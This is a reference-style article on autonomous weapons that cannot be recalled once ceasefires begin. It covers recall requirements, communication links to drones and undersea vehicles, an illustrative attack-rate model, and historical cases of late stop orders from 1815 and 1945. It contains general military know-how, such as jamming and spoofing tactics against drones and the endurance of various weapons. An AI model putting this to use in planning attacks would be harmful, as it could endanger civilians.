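# Autonomous weapons that cannot be recalled during ceasefires and crises

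## What recalling a weapon requires

An autonomous weapon can, once someone has activated it, select and attack targets without further human action. Some keep doing this after they lose contact with the people who launched them. That ability is useful in a war, but it means that leaders who have agreed to end the fighting may have no way to signal the weapons to stop.

One reason to make an uncrewed vehicle autonomous is that it can continue its mission when its communications are unreliable, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. With no communications at all, its operators cannot call it off if the political situation changes. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that attacks might then continue for some time after leaders agree to a ceasefire, or that the inability to stop completely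 might undermine the truce talks and so prolong the war.

Horowitz and Scharre did not think the problem was new, because political leaders have imperfect control over human forces too. Their example was the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty. Autonomous weapons may differ in how they behave once they are cut off. Horowitz and Scharre also pointed out that people can follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can set an instruction aside when it no longer fits. An autonomous system follows its programming whether or not the rules still make sense. A platoon without a radio may notice that the firing has stopped, or meet an enemy officer carrying a white flag, while a drone built to look for tanks will keep looking for them. This is a difference of degree,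 though, because human soldiers can also keep fighting after a peace treaty is signed, as they did at New Orleans.

### The terms

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is close to the one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and to the one the US Department of Defense adopted in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Neither definition binds anyone else, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The US definition may also change. The department reissued its directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a study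 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

The definition covers some old and simple devices. The ICRC counts mines, the automatic guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which are aerial weapons that circle over an area until they find a target to crash into. Each strikes when a sensor reading matches a stored "target profile", so the user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit or when. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

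Most of these weapons pose no recall problem at present. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. For example, a ship's crew can switch off the ship's gun. Recall is a problem for weapons that move, attack and work out of contact, and it is hard to say how many of those there are. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A government can change that doctrine and policy much faster than it can redesign a weapon.

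To recall a weapon is to make it stop attacking after it has been sent out, whether it returns, shuts down or destroys itself. A stop order is an instruction from political or military leaders to cease attacks. A weapon is in lost link when it cannot exchange messages with its operator.

A ceasefire is an agreed or declared halt to fighting, and it may be temporary or local. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire in April 2026. The next day, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that "a ceasefire is a pause", according to TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). Pakistan's prime minister, who had mediated, thought the ceasefire covered Lebanon, but Israel's prime minister disagreed. Recall is harder when a ceasefire is temporary, because commanders have a reason to keep weapons out and ready. It is also harder when a ceasefire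 is local, because somebody has to know which weapons must stop and which can continue.

Two further terms describe how a conflict can grow without anyone choosing a bigger war. Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody intended. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that the other side takes as more serious than the actor expected. Suppose a navy sends armed drones into disputed waters as a warning. If its rival reads this as the start of an attack, the escalation is inadvertent. If one of the drones then sinks a ship after its own government has ordered a halt, and the war resumes, the escalation is accidental. The drone worked as designed, but its government no longer wanted it to attack.

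### Four requirements

On the morning of 8 April 2026, hours after the US–Iran ceasefire was announced, an American B-52 bomber landed at RAF Fairford in England with its weapons still under its wings. It had taken off the day before. TWZ took this as a sign that the United States had called off some strikes immediately after the announcement. If that is right, someone at headquarters knew that this bomber was in the air and needed to be told, a message reached it, the crew could tell that the message came from their own command, and they were able to turn round and land. An autonomous weapon needs an equivalent of each of these four conditions, and a recall fails if any one is missing.

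Recalling a weapon requires a communication channel that reaches it. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, it was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They navigated using stored images of the terrain. A person had chosen the gas station, but the drone was to choose its own target on the final approach, and its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that it failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks. If Moscow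 had ordered a halt a minute after launch, the drone could not have received the order. This account comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who studied the wreckage. The reporters saw two other drones from the attack, but not the one that killed the civilians.

**An order the weapon can recognise as genuine.** Any weapon that obeys stop orders gives the enemy a reason to forge one. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the dangers of using autonomous weapons in war. The natural defence is to make the weapon ignore any order without proof of origin, such as a secret code, but a strict check can also block a genuine order. No public case of this has come to light, but a hypothetical one shows how it could happen. A loitering munition takes off carrying that day's codes, and an air raid then destroys the headquarters that holds the matching set.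 That evening a surviving deputy broadcasts the ceasefire by radio. The munition receives the message, finds no valid code and discards it.

**The weapon needs a mechanism that makes it stop.** A bomber can land with its bombs. A drone built to crash into its target may have no means of landing, so engineers must build in a way to shut it down or make it self-destruct. An ordinary contact mine has no mechanism that could act on an order. Even when a mechanism exists, the weapon can act too fast for anyone to use it. The ICRC discusses weapons that select and attack targets before the user has time to intervene. An off switch is of little help against a strike that such a weapon has already begun.

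The law partly supports this requirement. Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC concludes that designers must let the user monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. But this duty exists to protect civilians. A weapon that hits a warship an hour after a ceasefire begins might wreck the ceasefire without breaching the duty, since a warship is still a military target.

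**A recall requires commanders who know which weapons are still out.** Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that ran much of the country's side of the 2026 war, fights under 31 separate commands so that it can survive the loss of its leaders. A March brief from The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group in New York, describes units with their own intelligence, weapons stockpiles and command systems. When Iranian weapons struck Oman early in the war, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi blamed a mistake by units that could not be directly reached. These were human units, and broken communications contributed to the problem. But a government that learns of a strike on a neutral neighbour afterwards is unlikely to have a list of what each unit has in the air, and without one it cannot tell whether a recall is complete. Autonomous weapons add another problem, because a stop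 order needs to travel only one way but confirmation needs a reply. If a weapon can receive signals but not transmit them, its commander has to guess whether it has followed the order.

### Why militaries accept lost link

Militaries send out weapons that nobody can contact because the alternative is often a weapon that does not work. An enemy can stop a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link, but this does not work on a drone that needs no link. Transmitting also reveals a craft's position, which matters if it relies on stealth. Radio signals also fade with distance or are blocked by the horizon, and an uncrewed undersea vehicle (a submarine drone) is out of ordinary radio contact whenever it is submerged. Horowitz and Scharre, in their paper for CNAS, mention only unreliable communications in general, but jamming, stealth and distance are the usual causes. The ability to operate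 without contact creates the recall problem, but it is also what the buyer wanted, so better engineering alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

### Whether it has happened

Apart from mines, no autonomous weapon is publicly documented to have broken a ceasefire because nobody could recall it. The evidence for this concern is indirect and comes in two parts that have not yet been connected.

Autonomous weapons have killed people. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who favours new rules on such weapons, describes what was probably the first case in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026). About two years earlier, ten Ukrainian drones had come down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic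 and International Studies told reporters that the later Zaporizhzhia strike was the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Both attacks happened during open war, when no stop order was in force, and nobody is known to have wanted to recall either weapon.

Attacks do continue after ceasefires begin. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it had intercepted 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones since the ceasefire with Iran, and Qatar reported seven missiles and many more drones, according to The Soufan Center's *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse* (2026). Kuwait and Saudi Arabia made similar reports. Iran had warned that word of the agreement would take time to reach its units. This is the closest example to the case that Horowitz and Scharre described, but people launched these attacks. The Soufan Center could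 not tell whether they continued because of decentralised command or because groups within the Revolutionary Guards opposed the deal. Only the first would count as a failure to deliver a stop order, since the second would be disobedience, which no radio link would have prevented.

Later incidents do not fill the gap. In June 2026, about a week after the United States and Iran formally extended their ceasefire, American forces struck targets in Iran after an Iranian drone attacked a commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *U.S. strikes targets in Iran after Iranian drone attack on cargo ship* (2026) describes the drone strike as an Iranian attack, not as a failed recall.

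The lack of a known case counts somewhat against the worry, but these weapons are new, few have seen combat, and fewer still can have been in the air when a ceasefire began. Such a case would also be hard to detect. If a drone without an antenna hit a fuel depot two hours after a ceasefire began, people on the ground would see the same thing as if an officer had ordered the strike. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had several largely intact drones and an unencrypted computer to study, but the New York Times account of how the weapon worked did not appear until seven weeks after the explosion.

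## How long attacks continue after a stop order

After leaders order a halt, a deployed weapon can keep attacking until it receives and obeys the order or can no longer attack. Its remaining life is the time left before fuel, battery or a timer ends its ability to attack. If the weapon never receives the order, remaining life is the only limit, so a missile with twenty minutes of fuel can remain a threat for up to twenty minutes, and a submarine drone with a month of battery for up to a month.

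### From the leader to the transmitter

A stop order starts as a political decision. Staff officers then turn it into a military instruction that specifies who must stop, where, and from what time. Headquarters sends the instruction to the units that launched the weapons, and someone with a transmitter sends it to each weapon. A delay at any step delays all the later ones.

Leaders can allow for some of the delay by agreeing on a start time in advance. The ceasefire between Israel and Iran in June 2025 took effect at midnight, US Eastern time. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group that maps conflicts, counted five Iranian missile attacks on Israel in the seven hours before the deadline and two after it, at 12:06 am and about 3:25 am. The 12:06 attack could have come from a launch crew that had not yet heard about the ceasefire. The later attack is harder to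 explain that way. It may have been retaliation, since Israel bombed Tehran before and after the deadline.

In April 2026 Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, used a statement on state media to order all units to stop firing, India TV (2026) reported. Such a broadcast can reach a crew whose headquarters no longer exists. Attacks still hit oil facilities in Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait in the first 12 hours of the ceasefire, according to Axios' *Iran ceasefire clouded by confusion, contradictions* (2026). US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed poor command and control in Iran and said some commanders were out of reach.

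The United States had helped to cut Iranian units off from their commanders. At the same briefing, transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached* (2026), General Caine said that American forces had destroyed more than 2,000 command and control nodes. TWZ adds that an internet blackout further weakened Iran's control over its units. Attacking an enemy's communications works during a war, but it also slows the enemy's stop order when the war ends.

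The 12 hours are an unreliable measure of that delay. Iran described its attacks as retaliation for strikes on its territory, including one on a refinery, but an American official denied that the United States or Israel had hit the refinery. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iranian fire stopped for a time and then appeared to restart. If slow delivery of the order fully explained the attacks, they should have declined as more units received it. A pause followed by new attacks looks more like a decision, although scattered units acting on their own could also produce an uneven pattern.

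A missile crew can act on a television announcement like Khamenei's, but an autonomous weapon such as a drone responds only to a signal in the format its control system accepts. To stop it, somebody still needs a working transmitter within range and the right codes.

### Links to weapons in the air

Most small drones take their commands by line-of-sight radio, so a stop order reaches them almost instantly while the link works. Hills and the horizon block the signal. A Ukrainian operator interviewed for Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study, said that an off-the-shelf Mavic quadcopter can fly 3 km. With better antennas and signal boosters, the operator's unit could send one 15 km out and back, given some luck and no jamming.

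A drone's behaviour under jamming depends on how its makers programmed it. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that some drones fly on and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Turning back is a kind of automatic recall that would be reassuring in a ceasefire, but in a war the enemy can exploit it. Secret's unit switches its jammer on and off so that the drone repeatedly turns back and comes forward until it runs out of fuel. For a time the unit also posed as the Russian operator and sent a command to reconnect. The drone disconnected from its real controller, failed to find a new one and fell to the ground.

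Some drones avoid jamming by unreeling an optical fibre that carries the operator's commands, so the operator can call off the attack as long as the fibre holds. Others let an onboard computer finish the flight, which may leave no operator to carry out a stop order. Molloy found both methods in wide use. Ordinary radio control has also survived, because drone makers have spread control signals over many more frequencies and neither side has enough jammers to cover them all.

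Jamming can also stop a recall order from reaching a drone when a ceasefire begins. By December 2026 Kyiv had two electronic warfare "domes", one to disrupt satellite navigation and one to disrupt radio control, according to the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Drones with autonomous guidance still got through, and an attack on 2 December killed at least nine people. If Moscow had tried to recall a drone that did have a radio link, the same jamming would have blocked the order. To let the order through, Ukraine would have had to switch off part of its defences while armed drones were overhead.

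A satellite link lets an operator control a weapon beyond the horizon. FlightGlobal reports that Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, has a link that lets an operator choose targets throughout its six-hour flight, so the operator can presumably also decide not to attack at any point in that time. But the link depends on whoever runs the satellites. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, covered all Ukrainian-controlled territory and the areas along the front line. Kryzhanivska (2026) wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that after three days every mission that used the service had reportedly failed. Those missions included hunting Russian drones, and nobody was trying to recall a weapon, but a stop order sent over the same service would also have depended on a private company's settings.

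### Reaching a submerged craft

Seawater absorbs radio waves quickly, so deeper craft are harder to reach, according to *Vigil finale* (2021), a guide from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Navies therefore use very-low-frequency (VLF) radio, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, whose waves are 10 to 100 km long, travel around the world and penetrate some way below the surface. *Evolution of VLF and LF Systems* (Gast, 2019) gives the radiated power of most transmitters as 500 to 1,000 kilowatts and their typical data rate as about 200 bits per second. Gast, a former German naval officer, sells naval communication systems, but the figures describe equipment already in service. An older American broadcast ran at 50 baud (signal changes per second), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*.

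A rate of 200 bits per second is far too slow for video but fast enough for a stop order. A 1,000-bit message has room for a short command and a code to prove its origin, and takes five seconds to send. The harder problem is that the link carries no reply. A US Navy plan from the mid-1990s, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Shipboard Communications Equipment*, describes the very-low-frequency broadcast as shore-to-submarine only. The system also serves crewed submarines that have specialised receivers and long trailing antennas. A small drone would need its own equipment that worked at its usual depth.

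Radio signals at extremely low frequencies, below 3 kilohertz, reach deeper underwater but carry even less information. Lincoln Laboratory's *Long-Range Terrestrial Communications* describes an early test in which the submerged USS Tinosa, in the North Atlantic, received a 20-character message from the United States at 0.03 bits per second. If each character took five bits, the message needed almost an hour. Navies therefore used such signals mainly to alert submarines. According to the Association of Old Crows' *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF*, a message told the submarine to "phone home", and when it was safe the crew came up to a shallower depth and made contact by faster radio. A few letters can also stand for a longer order that both ends have agreed on beforehand, and "stop attacking" could be one such order.

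Acoustic modems send data under water using sound, which travels at about 1.5 km per second and carries much better than radio. They usually work over a few kilometres, so a ship, a buoy or another drone has to be close to the weapon, and somebody has to know roughly where it is. Anyone listening can also pick up the transmission and learn that something is there. An acoustic link therefore suits a vehicle patrolling near its own base better than one waiting off an enemy coast.

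The remaining option is for the craft to come up at set times, raise an antenna mast and check for orders by satellite. It can also reply this way, but according to the Navy's plan, the mast is detectable and reduces the submarine's stealth. If a drone checks in every 24 hours and the order comes at a random moment, the order waits 12 hours on average and 24 at most. A commander worried about detection will want longer gaps, and every extra day between contacts adds half a day to the average wait.

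### How long different weapons last

Small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through video goggles, are out of control for the shortest time. Ukrainian manufacturers fit many of them with TFL-1, a guidance module from the company The Fourth Law. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* describes how the pilot locks on to a target and the onboard computer then flies the drone into it, even under jamming. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives the distance as the final 400 to 500 metres, which takes less than 20 seconds at 100 km per hour. Because a person picks the target, these drones do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but recalling them during those seconds may be just as impossible.

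DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukrainian factories produce tens of thousands of drones with TFL modules every month, and that a newer model has a range of 40 km. Even a flight of that length takes only 24 minutes at 100 km per hour. An army could have hundreds of these drones in the air when a ceasefire begins and none still flying half an hour later.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes guidance modules as compact chips with software, sometimes with a camera, that fit everything from small FPV drones to long-range strike drones. Kryzhanivska reported in November 2026 that Ukrainian drones had hit a target almost 3,000 km away. At 200 km per hour, that flight takes about 15 hours. After the December attack on Kyiv, Kryzhanivska also wrote that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.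 A long-range drone with that ability and no communications link could reach its target most of a day after the order to stop.

Anti-ship missiles are much faster. The American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile can select targets or tell them apart with its own sensors, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). A missile flying at 900 km per hour covers 300 km in 20 minutes. It can strike after a stop order only if the order comes during those minutes, but if it sinks a ship, it can do far more damage than a small drone.

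Loitering munitions can stay in the air for hours. Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), searches for enemy radars and dives on them. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous" and fire-and-forget, and according to IAI's website, users can launch it without knowing where the target is. Palladyne AI, which markets the weapon, gives a mission time of up to nine hours. Unlike the newer Harop, Harpy does not need an operator. The side under attack can protect itself by turning its radars off, because Harpy homes in on their signals. But in the first hours of a ceasefire, doing so would leave it without radar coverage when it is least sure that the enemy has stopped.

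Undersea vehicles can operate for weeks. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026), an Atlantic Council report on a wargame about Taiwan, discusses long-range drones that would carry explosive warheads and act mostly on pre-programmed instructions, with little contact while submerged. US law defines the class as having a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles. At three knots, that distance takes two weeks, and a vehicle that spends part of its time waiting could last longer. These systems are still in development. Garlauskas notes that current Pentagon restrictions on autonomous attacks may be hard to meet when the drone cannot contact anyone authorized to approve the strike, so the United States may never use them in this way.

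Naval mines outlast all of these because they do not have to move, and some can wait for years.

| Weapon | How long it can keep attacking | Contact after launch |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Under 20 seconds after lock-on, at 100 km/h | Radio or fibre, often lost near the target |
| Anti-ship missile | About 20 minutes for 300 km, at 900 km/h | Depends on the model |
| Harop | Up to 6 hours | Satellite link throughout |
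| Harpy | Up to 9 hours | Needs none |
| Long-range strike drone | About 15 hours for 3,000 km, at 200 km/h | Depends on the model |
| Long-range undersea vehicle | Two weeks or more, at 3 knots | Little while submerged |
| Naval mine | Up to years | Often none |

The Harop and Harpy figures come from published descriptions. The other times, except the mine's, are calculated from a distance and an assumed speed, so the times for real weapons will differ.

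### A simple model

The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented inputs. Suppose that N weapons are out when leaders give the order, and that each can attack only once. Each finds and attacks a target at an average rate λ (lambda) per hour or per day. D is the time until the weapon receives the order, and L is its remaining life. Then:

**Expected attacks after the order = N × E[1 − exp(−λ × min(D, L))]**

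The weapon stops at D or L, whichever comes first, so the formula uses the shorter time, min(D, L). For a single-use weapon that attacks at rate λ, 1 − exp(−λt) is the chance that it has attacked by time t. This chance rises from zero towards 1 over time. E is the average over all the weapons, which may have different values of D and L. The model assumes that a weapon stops as soon as it receives the order.

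Suppose forty loitering munitions with no communications link are in the air when the stop order is given. Some have just taken off and others are nearly out of fuel, so their remaining flight times are spread evenly between 0 and 6 hours. If each attacks at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the model gives about 9.9 attacks after the order. About six come in the first two hours, three in the next two, and fewer than one in the last two. Attacks end after six hours because no munitions are still flying.

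In another case, twenty undersea vehicles each have 30 days of battery left, no contact, and a rate of 0.01 attacks per day. The expected total is lower, about 5.2 attacks, but the weekly number falls only slightly, from 1.4 in the first week to 1.1 in the fourth. If the vehicles act independently, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one attacks after the third week, when diplomats may be well into peace talks.

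If the same vehicles surface once a day to check for orders, the expected number of attacks after a stop order falls to about 0.1, because the average vehicle has half a day to attack instead of 30 days. The chance of any attack drops from near certainty to about one in ten. Proposed remedies therefore often include contact schedules and expiry timers.

Short-lived weapons therefore produce a burst of attacks that soon ends, while long-lived ones leave a smaller daily risk that lasts for weeks. The speed of the order matters most for weapons in the air, but for those under water it matters more that they have some contact at all. If the forty loitering munitions have a working link and the order takes one hour to get through, about 3.5 attacks still follow. If it takes six hours, the link prevents no attacks, because every munition has already attacked or run out of fuel. For the undersea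 vehicles, an extra 12 hours of delay at headquarters raises the expected number of attacks only from 0.1 to 0.2.

### What the model leaves out

The attack rate will change after a ceasefire. If warships go home and the rate for the undersea vehicles halves, the 5.2 attacks without contact fall to 2.8. But a ceasefire also brings merchant ships back to waters they had avoided. If the vehicles cannot reliably distinguish tankers from troop carriers, the rate could double instead, giving 9.0 attacks, some of them on civilians.

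Rates also differ between weapons. Suppose that ten of the vehicles wait in a busy strait, with a rate of 0.02 per day, and ten wait in empty water, with a rate of zero. The average is still 0.01, but the expected number of attacks falls from 5.2 to 4.5, because a vehicle in the strait that has already attacked cannot attack again when later opportunities arise. Batteries also fail early, and defenders find and destroy some of the weapons. The model counts all attempted attacks, including those that miss or hit a decoy.

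Assuming that every weapon obeys the order understates attacks in the daily-contact case more than any other assumption does. If one of the twenty vehicles has a broken antenna and misses every contact, that vehicle alone adds about 0.26 expected attacks over the 30 days, nearly three times as many as the other nineteen combined.

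## Stop orders that reached human forces late

People also receive stop orders late. An American warship did not learn that the War of 1812 had ended until more than four months after the peace took effect, and in May 1945 a German submarine waited a week for clear orders to stop fighting. Both crews could pick up the news in other ways and decide what to do.

### The War of 1812

British and American negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814, but under Article 1 hostilities were to cease only once both governments had ratified it. They had not yet done so on 8 January 1815, when an American force under Andrew Jackson beat a British army at New Orleans. Many accounts say instead that the war was already over and the soldiers had not heard. The National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* repeats this error in its introduction, where it places the battle "after the official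 peace".

Britain ratified the treaty within days, but it did not reach Washington until 14 February, Christopher Klein writes on History.com. The Senate approved it two days later. President Madison signed it on 17 February, according to the USS Constitution Museum (2015), and the war ended 40 days after the battle.

Britain had chosen to leave this gap. The National Park Service's *The Treaty of Ghent* explains that Britain feared the Americans would ask for changes to the text, so it told the official who carried the treaty across the Atlantic to stop hostilities only if the United States ratified it unaltered. Nobody had issued a stop order by 8 January, so the forces at New Orleans did not miss one. Faster communications might still have prevented the battle by letting the Senate vote sooner, but the battle is a weak example of leaders' imperfect control over their forces, which is how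 Horowitz and Scharre used it in their CNAS paper.

The Battle of New Orleans made Jackson a national hero but did not change the terms of peace. Both sides had agreed to return territory taken during the war or after the signing, so the National Park Service doubts that a British capture of the city would have reopened the treaty. Historians cited in Military Times' *New clues reveal Battle of New Orleans pivotal nature* (2015) are less sure that Britain would have honored the treaty, because of secret orders that London gave the British commander in October 1814.

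The main delays happened at sea. As soon as the treaty was ratified, Article 2 required both governments to order their forces to stop fighting. It also set a deadline for each region, based roughly on how long the news would take to arrive. Governments had to return any enemy vessel their ships captured after the local deadline. The dates in the table are counted from 17 February 1815.

| Where the capture took place | Days allowed | Deadline |
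|---|---|---|
| North American coast from 23° to 50° north, and out to 36° west | 12 | 1 March |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, British and Irish Channels, Gulf of Mexico, West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| North Sea, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| South Atlantic as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| Rest of the world | 120 | 17 June |

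The Treaty of Ghent's deadlines for captures at sea applied whether or not a captain had heard that the war was over. Their stated purpose was to prevent "all causes of complaint" about late captures. Both governments expected some of their ships to keep fighting and agreed in advance how to handle it. The frigate USS Constitution took two British warships near Madeira on 20 February 1815, three days after the war ended. This was well within the 30 days allowed there, so the treaty did not require the Americans to return them.

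The last shots came on 30 June, according to a second article from the USS Constitution Museum (2015). The American sloop Peacock met the Nautilus, a small cruiser of the British East India Company, in the Sunda Strait between Java and Sumatra. The strait lies south of the equator, so its deadline had passed 43 days earlier. The crew of the Nautilus told the American captain, Lewis Warrington, about the peace. According to *Peacock (Sloop-of-War)*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, Warrington suspected a trick and demanded that the British lower their flag. When they refused, the Peacock fired a broadside that killed or wounded fifteen people. Warrington then boarded the Nautilus, confirmed the news and let the ship go. A court of inquiry later cleared him.

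Warrington had received a true message from a sender he had good reason to distrust, and he could check it only after he had fired. The treaty's remedy allowed him to return the ship but could not undo the deaths.

### German submarines in May 1945

By 1945 radio could carry a stop order across an ocean almost at once, but only to a ship that could receive it. Admiral Karl Dönitz became Germany's head of state after Hitler killed himself on 30 April, and tried to surrender to Britain and the United States but not to the Soviet Union. On 4 May, as a gesture of good faith, he ordered German ships and submarines at sea to cease hostilities from 8 am the next day. The order exempted ships evacuating soldiers and civilians from East Prussia, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic*.

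According to Stephen Roskill's official British history of the war at sea, quoted in Hoheisel-Huxmann's *Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511* (2000), the stop order was broadcast at 3:14 pm, when forty-five German submarines were in the Atlantic. Many did not receive it, some received it and disregarded it, and only eight obeyed at once. Delay and disobedience therefore both occurred, but historians still disagree about which explains the two best-known attacks.

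At 5:40 pm on 5 May, the submarine U-853 torpedoed the Black Point, an American coal ship, off Point Judith, Rhode Island. Twelve men died. American warships found the submarine that evening and attacked it until the next day, killing all 54 crew.

Hamilton argues in *A Re-evaluation of U-853's Final War Patrol* that the boat's 24-year-old captain, Helmut Frömsdorf, probably never received the stop order, though many writers have blamed him for a reckless attack in pursuit of a medal. U-853 had a snorkel, a mast that drew in air so that the boat could run its diesel engines under water. Boats with snorkels stayed submerged for most of a patrol, which strained their radio equipment. In November 1944 German submarine command warned its captains that long snorkel cruises "make heavy demands on the aerials". Reception also got worse with depth, and Hamilton thinks U-853 spent the foggy morning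 of 5 May lying on the seabed.

Hamilton's other main evidence comes from the crew of a Yugoslav freighter that rescued the Black Point's survivors. They saw U-853 surface and several men on deck trying to deploy a yellow inflatable raft. Hamilton believes the raft was really a balloon for lifting a radio aerial, and that Frömsdorf wanted to confirm an order he had half heard. The radio trouble is much better documented than the balloon, since the witnesses described a raft and U-853's log sank with the boat. Even if it was a balloon, the men were seen with it after the torpedo hit, so it cannot show what Frömsdorf knew when he fired. The Naval History and Heritage Command thinks it more likely that he missed the order, while NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Mapping and Assessing Rhode Island’s Historic Submarines Using Synthetic Aperture Sonar* leaves the question open.

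Hamilton also suggests that other boats had reception problems, citing U-530, which fired at ships near New York on 4, 6 and 7 May and missed each time. But U-530 later sailed to Argentina instead of surrendering, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047* (2020). Its captain may have been unwilling to obey a stop order even if he received one.

At about 11 pm on 7 May, three days after Dönitz's order, U-2336 sank the last two ships, the merchant vessels Avondale Park and Sneland I, off the Scottish coast, killing nine people. Germany had signed its surrender early that morning, but it did not take effect until 11:01 pm on 8 May. The Courier's *Canada commemorates last merchant ship sunk by Germany off Fife* reports that the submarine's captain, Emil Klusmeier, claimed the order had never reached him. Scottish Shipwrecks points out that this was his first patrol in command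 and his last chance of a success. It adds that British detection cables on the seabed had picked up the submarine, but the people monitoring them ignored the signal.

The log of U-2326, a submarine of the same type hunting nearby, makes Klusmeier's claim more believable. U-2326 left Norway just after midnight on 4 May, before Dönitz's broadcast. In U-boat Archive's *(U-2326) Operation (War Log)* (1945), a British translation, its commander repeatedly notes that the radio received nothing. At about 7 am on 9 May, eight hours after the surrender took effect, he went to action stations and tried but failed to line up a shot at a tanker. A captain inventing an excuse for his captors would probably have left out the attempted attack. That evening he wrote that he had heard no radio orders since leaving port and that it was "uncannily quiet".

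A few hours later, U-2326's commander heard on Norwegian radio that Germany had surrendered. Early on 10 May, a convoy of eight merchant ships and four escorts passed in front of him. In U-boat Archive's *Rough Report of U-2326's Operation from 19th/27th April*, he explains that he did not attack because he was not sure whether the station had told the truth. His first complete orders arrived on the night of 11 May, a week after Dönitz had sent the first one.

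Other boats had less trouble. Adalbert Schnee, who commanded the newer U-2511, recalled that he received the order on 4 May and could stay in radio contact while submerged. He also said that he made a practice attack on a British cruiser a few hours later without firing, but the historian Axel Niestlé has argued that the two vessels cannot have met.

Dönitz also had to recall one of his own orders. On 5 May his staff apparently sent the codeword "Regenbogen" (rainbow), which told crews to sink their own submarines. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe* reports that he seems to have cancelled the order within eight minutes, but crews sank another 87 boats that day. Some may have opened the valves before the cancellation arrived, although eight minutes is too short a delay to explain all 87. Many crews probably chose to sink their boats rather than hand them over.

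These attacks did not stop the surrender. Germany had already lost the war, and General Eisenhower had insisted on unconditional terms, so Dönitz had little goodwill to lose. The submarine U-881, which had probably missed the order too, was preparing to attack an American aircraft carrier on 6 May when a destroyer escort sank it with all 54 men. The losses of U-881 and U-853 killed 108 German sailors, compared with the 21 people who died on the three merchant ships.

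On 8 May the Allies told the 49 German submarines still at sea to surface and fly a black flag, which let the Allies see who had obeyed. On 14 May American ships were still hunting for U-234, which had not answered hourly radio calls to surrender.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. The CIA had been running Operation Mongoose, a sabotage campaign against Cuba. On 30 October the Kennedy administration halted all sabotage while it negotiated with Moscow. By then three of ten planned six-man teams had already left for Cuba, according to a chronology compiled from declassified records by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

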